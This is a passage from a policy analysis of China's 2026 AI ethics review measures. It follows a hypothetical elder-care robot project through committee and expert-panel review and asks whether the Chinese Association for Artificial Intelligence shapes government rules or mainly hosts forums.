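CAST's signature does not show that the CAAI helped draft the measures or agreed with them. CAST supervises societies in many fields and could just as easily have asked the China Computer Federation for advice on AI. The Chinese Academy of Sciences also signed the measures, and few people would conclude that each of its institutes helped write them. CAST had signed the general measures in 2023 too, so it probably signed the AI version more because of its standing role in science policy than because of pressure from AI researchers.

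The signature also doesn't give CAST much power over the reviews. Under Article 29, the science ministry coordinates the supervision of science ethics nationwide, and the industry ministry, together with other departments, is responsible for AI ethics. The article assigns no separate task to CAST.

### One project under the 2026 measures

Suppose the company with the elder-care robot now has to submit its project for review. *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, an article in the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, includes an unofficial English translation of the whole procedure.

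Before applying, the company will want to know what the reviewers expect, but the measures are fairly general. For example, a robot should be able to cope with "open environments", but the measures set no limit on how often it may drop a pill box in a cluttered flat. (Chen makes a similar point about closed and open settings.) Under Article 34, learned societies can fill such gaps with specific norms and guidelines on AI ethics review in their fields. Article 4, which also covers group standards, encourages them to help write, test and promote standards. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, predicts in *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* that AI ethics standards will be "springing up like mushrooms".

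The project leader then sends the company's own ethics committee an application that describes the algorithms, data, tests and intended users, assesses the ethical risks, and includes an emergency plan and a pledge to follow the rules. A small company without a committee can pay a service centre to do the review. Local governments and ministries set up these centres at existing organisations, and the measures do not bar a learned society from hosting one. The centre would need full-time staff and would work under government supervision. The CAAI itself would have to host it, because the association's specialist committees are not legal persons.

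The committee or centre next chooses a procedure. Two reviewers are enough for a project that carries no more risk than daily life, but a machine that hands medicine to a frail 85-year-old woman would be unlikely to qualify. The normal procedure requires a meeting of at least five members, including experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. CAAI members could sit on the committee or attend as non-voting advisers, but they would take part as individuals rather than as representatives of the society.

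The reviewers look at six subjects: human well-being, fairness, control, transparency, accountability and privacy. In this case, they might ask whether the woman can stop the robot herself, whether the company keeps a record of each dose, and whether her son can watch the video without her consent. They have 30 days, or longer for complicated cases, to approve the project, send it back for changes or refuse it. If the company disagrees, it has three working days to appeal.

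The robot would probably need a further examination by government-appointed experts. The ministry's own guide, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), lists three kinds of project that do:

- systems combining people and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms and applications able to mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with risks to safety or health

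A robot that decides by itself when to give medicine seems to fit the last description. If she becomes attached to it, someone might argue that it also fits the first, although the measures define that category only loosely. The industry and science ministries draw up the list with other departments, and the measures give learned societies no formal role in the process.

The company applies to the provincial authorities, who appoint a panel of experts. A large state-owned company under the central government would apply to a ministry instead. The panel has another 30 days to check whether the first review followed the rules and reached a reasonable conclusion, and to reply. A CAAI member could be on the panel, but the authorities choose the experts. The company's committee or service centre then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion. The two stages could take two months even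 if nobody asks for changes.

A project may not need a second examination by the panel if the company already has to register or get approval under China's rules on generative AI, recommendation algorithms or deep synthesis (which covers deepfakes), and those procedures include ethics. This exemption could apply to a chatbot inside the robot but would not obviously cover the arm that hands over the pills.

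After approval, the reviewers recheck the project, normally at least every six months if it went to a panel and every twelve months otherwise, and they can suspend or stop it. The measures have no penalties of their own, as SESEC notes, and rely on existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress. Learned societies have no role in punishment, but they can train reviewers and engineers, study better review methods, and teach the public about AI ethics, all of which the measures encourage.

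Local practice may determine how much of this work societies do. In May 2026, the industry ministry began a pilot programme in the provincial-level regions that have national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Xinhua lists emotional dependence on AI among the growing risks behind the programme, so it may well address care robots. By late August, the ministry was organising trials of ethics review and services in several cities, as Jiang Huizi reported in *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (2026).

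### A channel to the state, or a host?

The CAAI may give researchers a way to influence the government. CAST's rules require national societies to help officials make decisions on a scientific basis. Dai Qionghai has advised the State Council, and officials attend the CAAI's conferences. The 2026 measures mention scientific societies in five articles. An official who wanted to know whether a proposed test for large models was realistic could find someone to ask at a CAAI meeting, and a conversation like that would not appear in a press report.

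The published record better fits the less flattering view that the CAAI mainly hosts forums while government bodies write the rules. Government committees wrote the principles and the norms, Party and state offices issued the opinions, and ministries issued the review measures together with CAST and other central bodies. Research institutes or individual CAAI members may have helped the drafters, but the documents do not credit the CAAI.

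At the two 2026 meetings, most of the visible communication also went from the state to the researchers. Officials described their plans and promised support, and the press reports do not mention any researcher proposing a rule change. I would not expect much criticism of ministries at an opening ceremony, so this is limited evidence about what people said in private.

Both views could be partly right, since a society can pass on expert advice without controlling what officials do with it. The five articles give only limited help in choosing between them, because they permit or encourage work by any scientific society but do not require ministries to listen to one. Better evidence would be a CAAI guideline under Article 34 that a service centre used to judge a project, or a CAAI standard that a ministry cited in a later rule.
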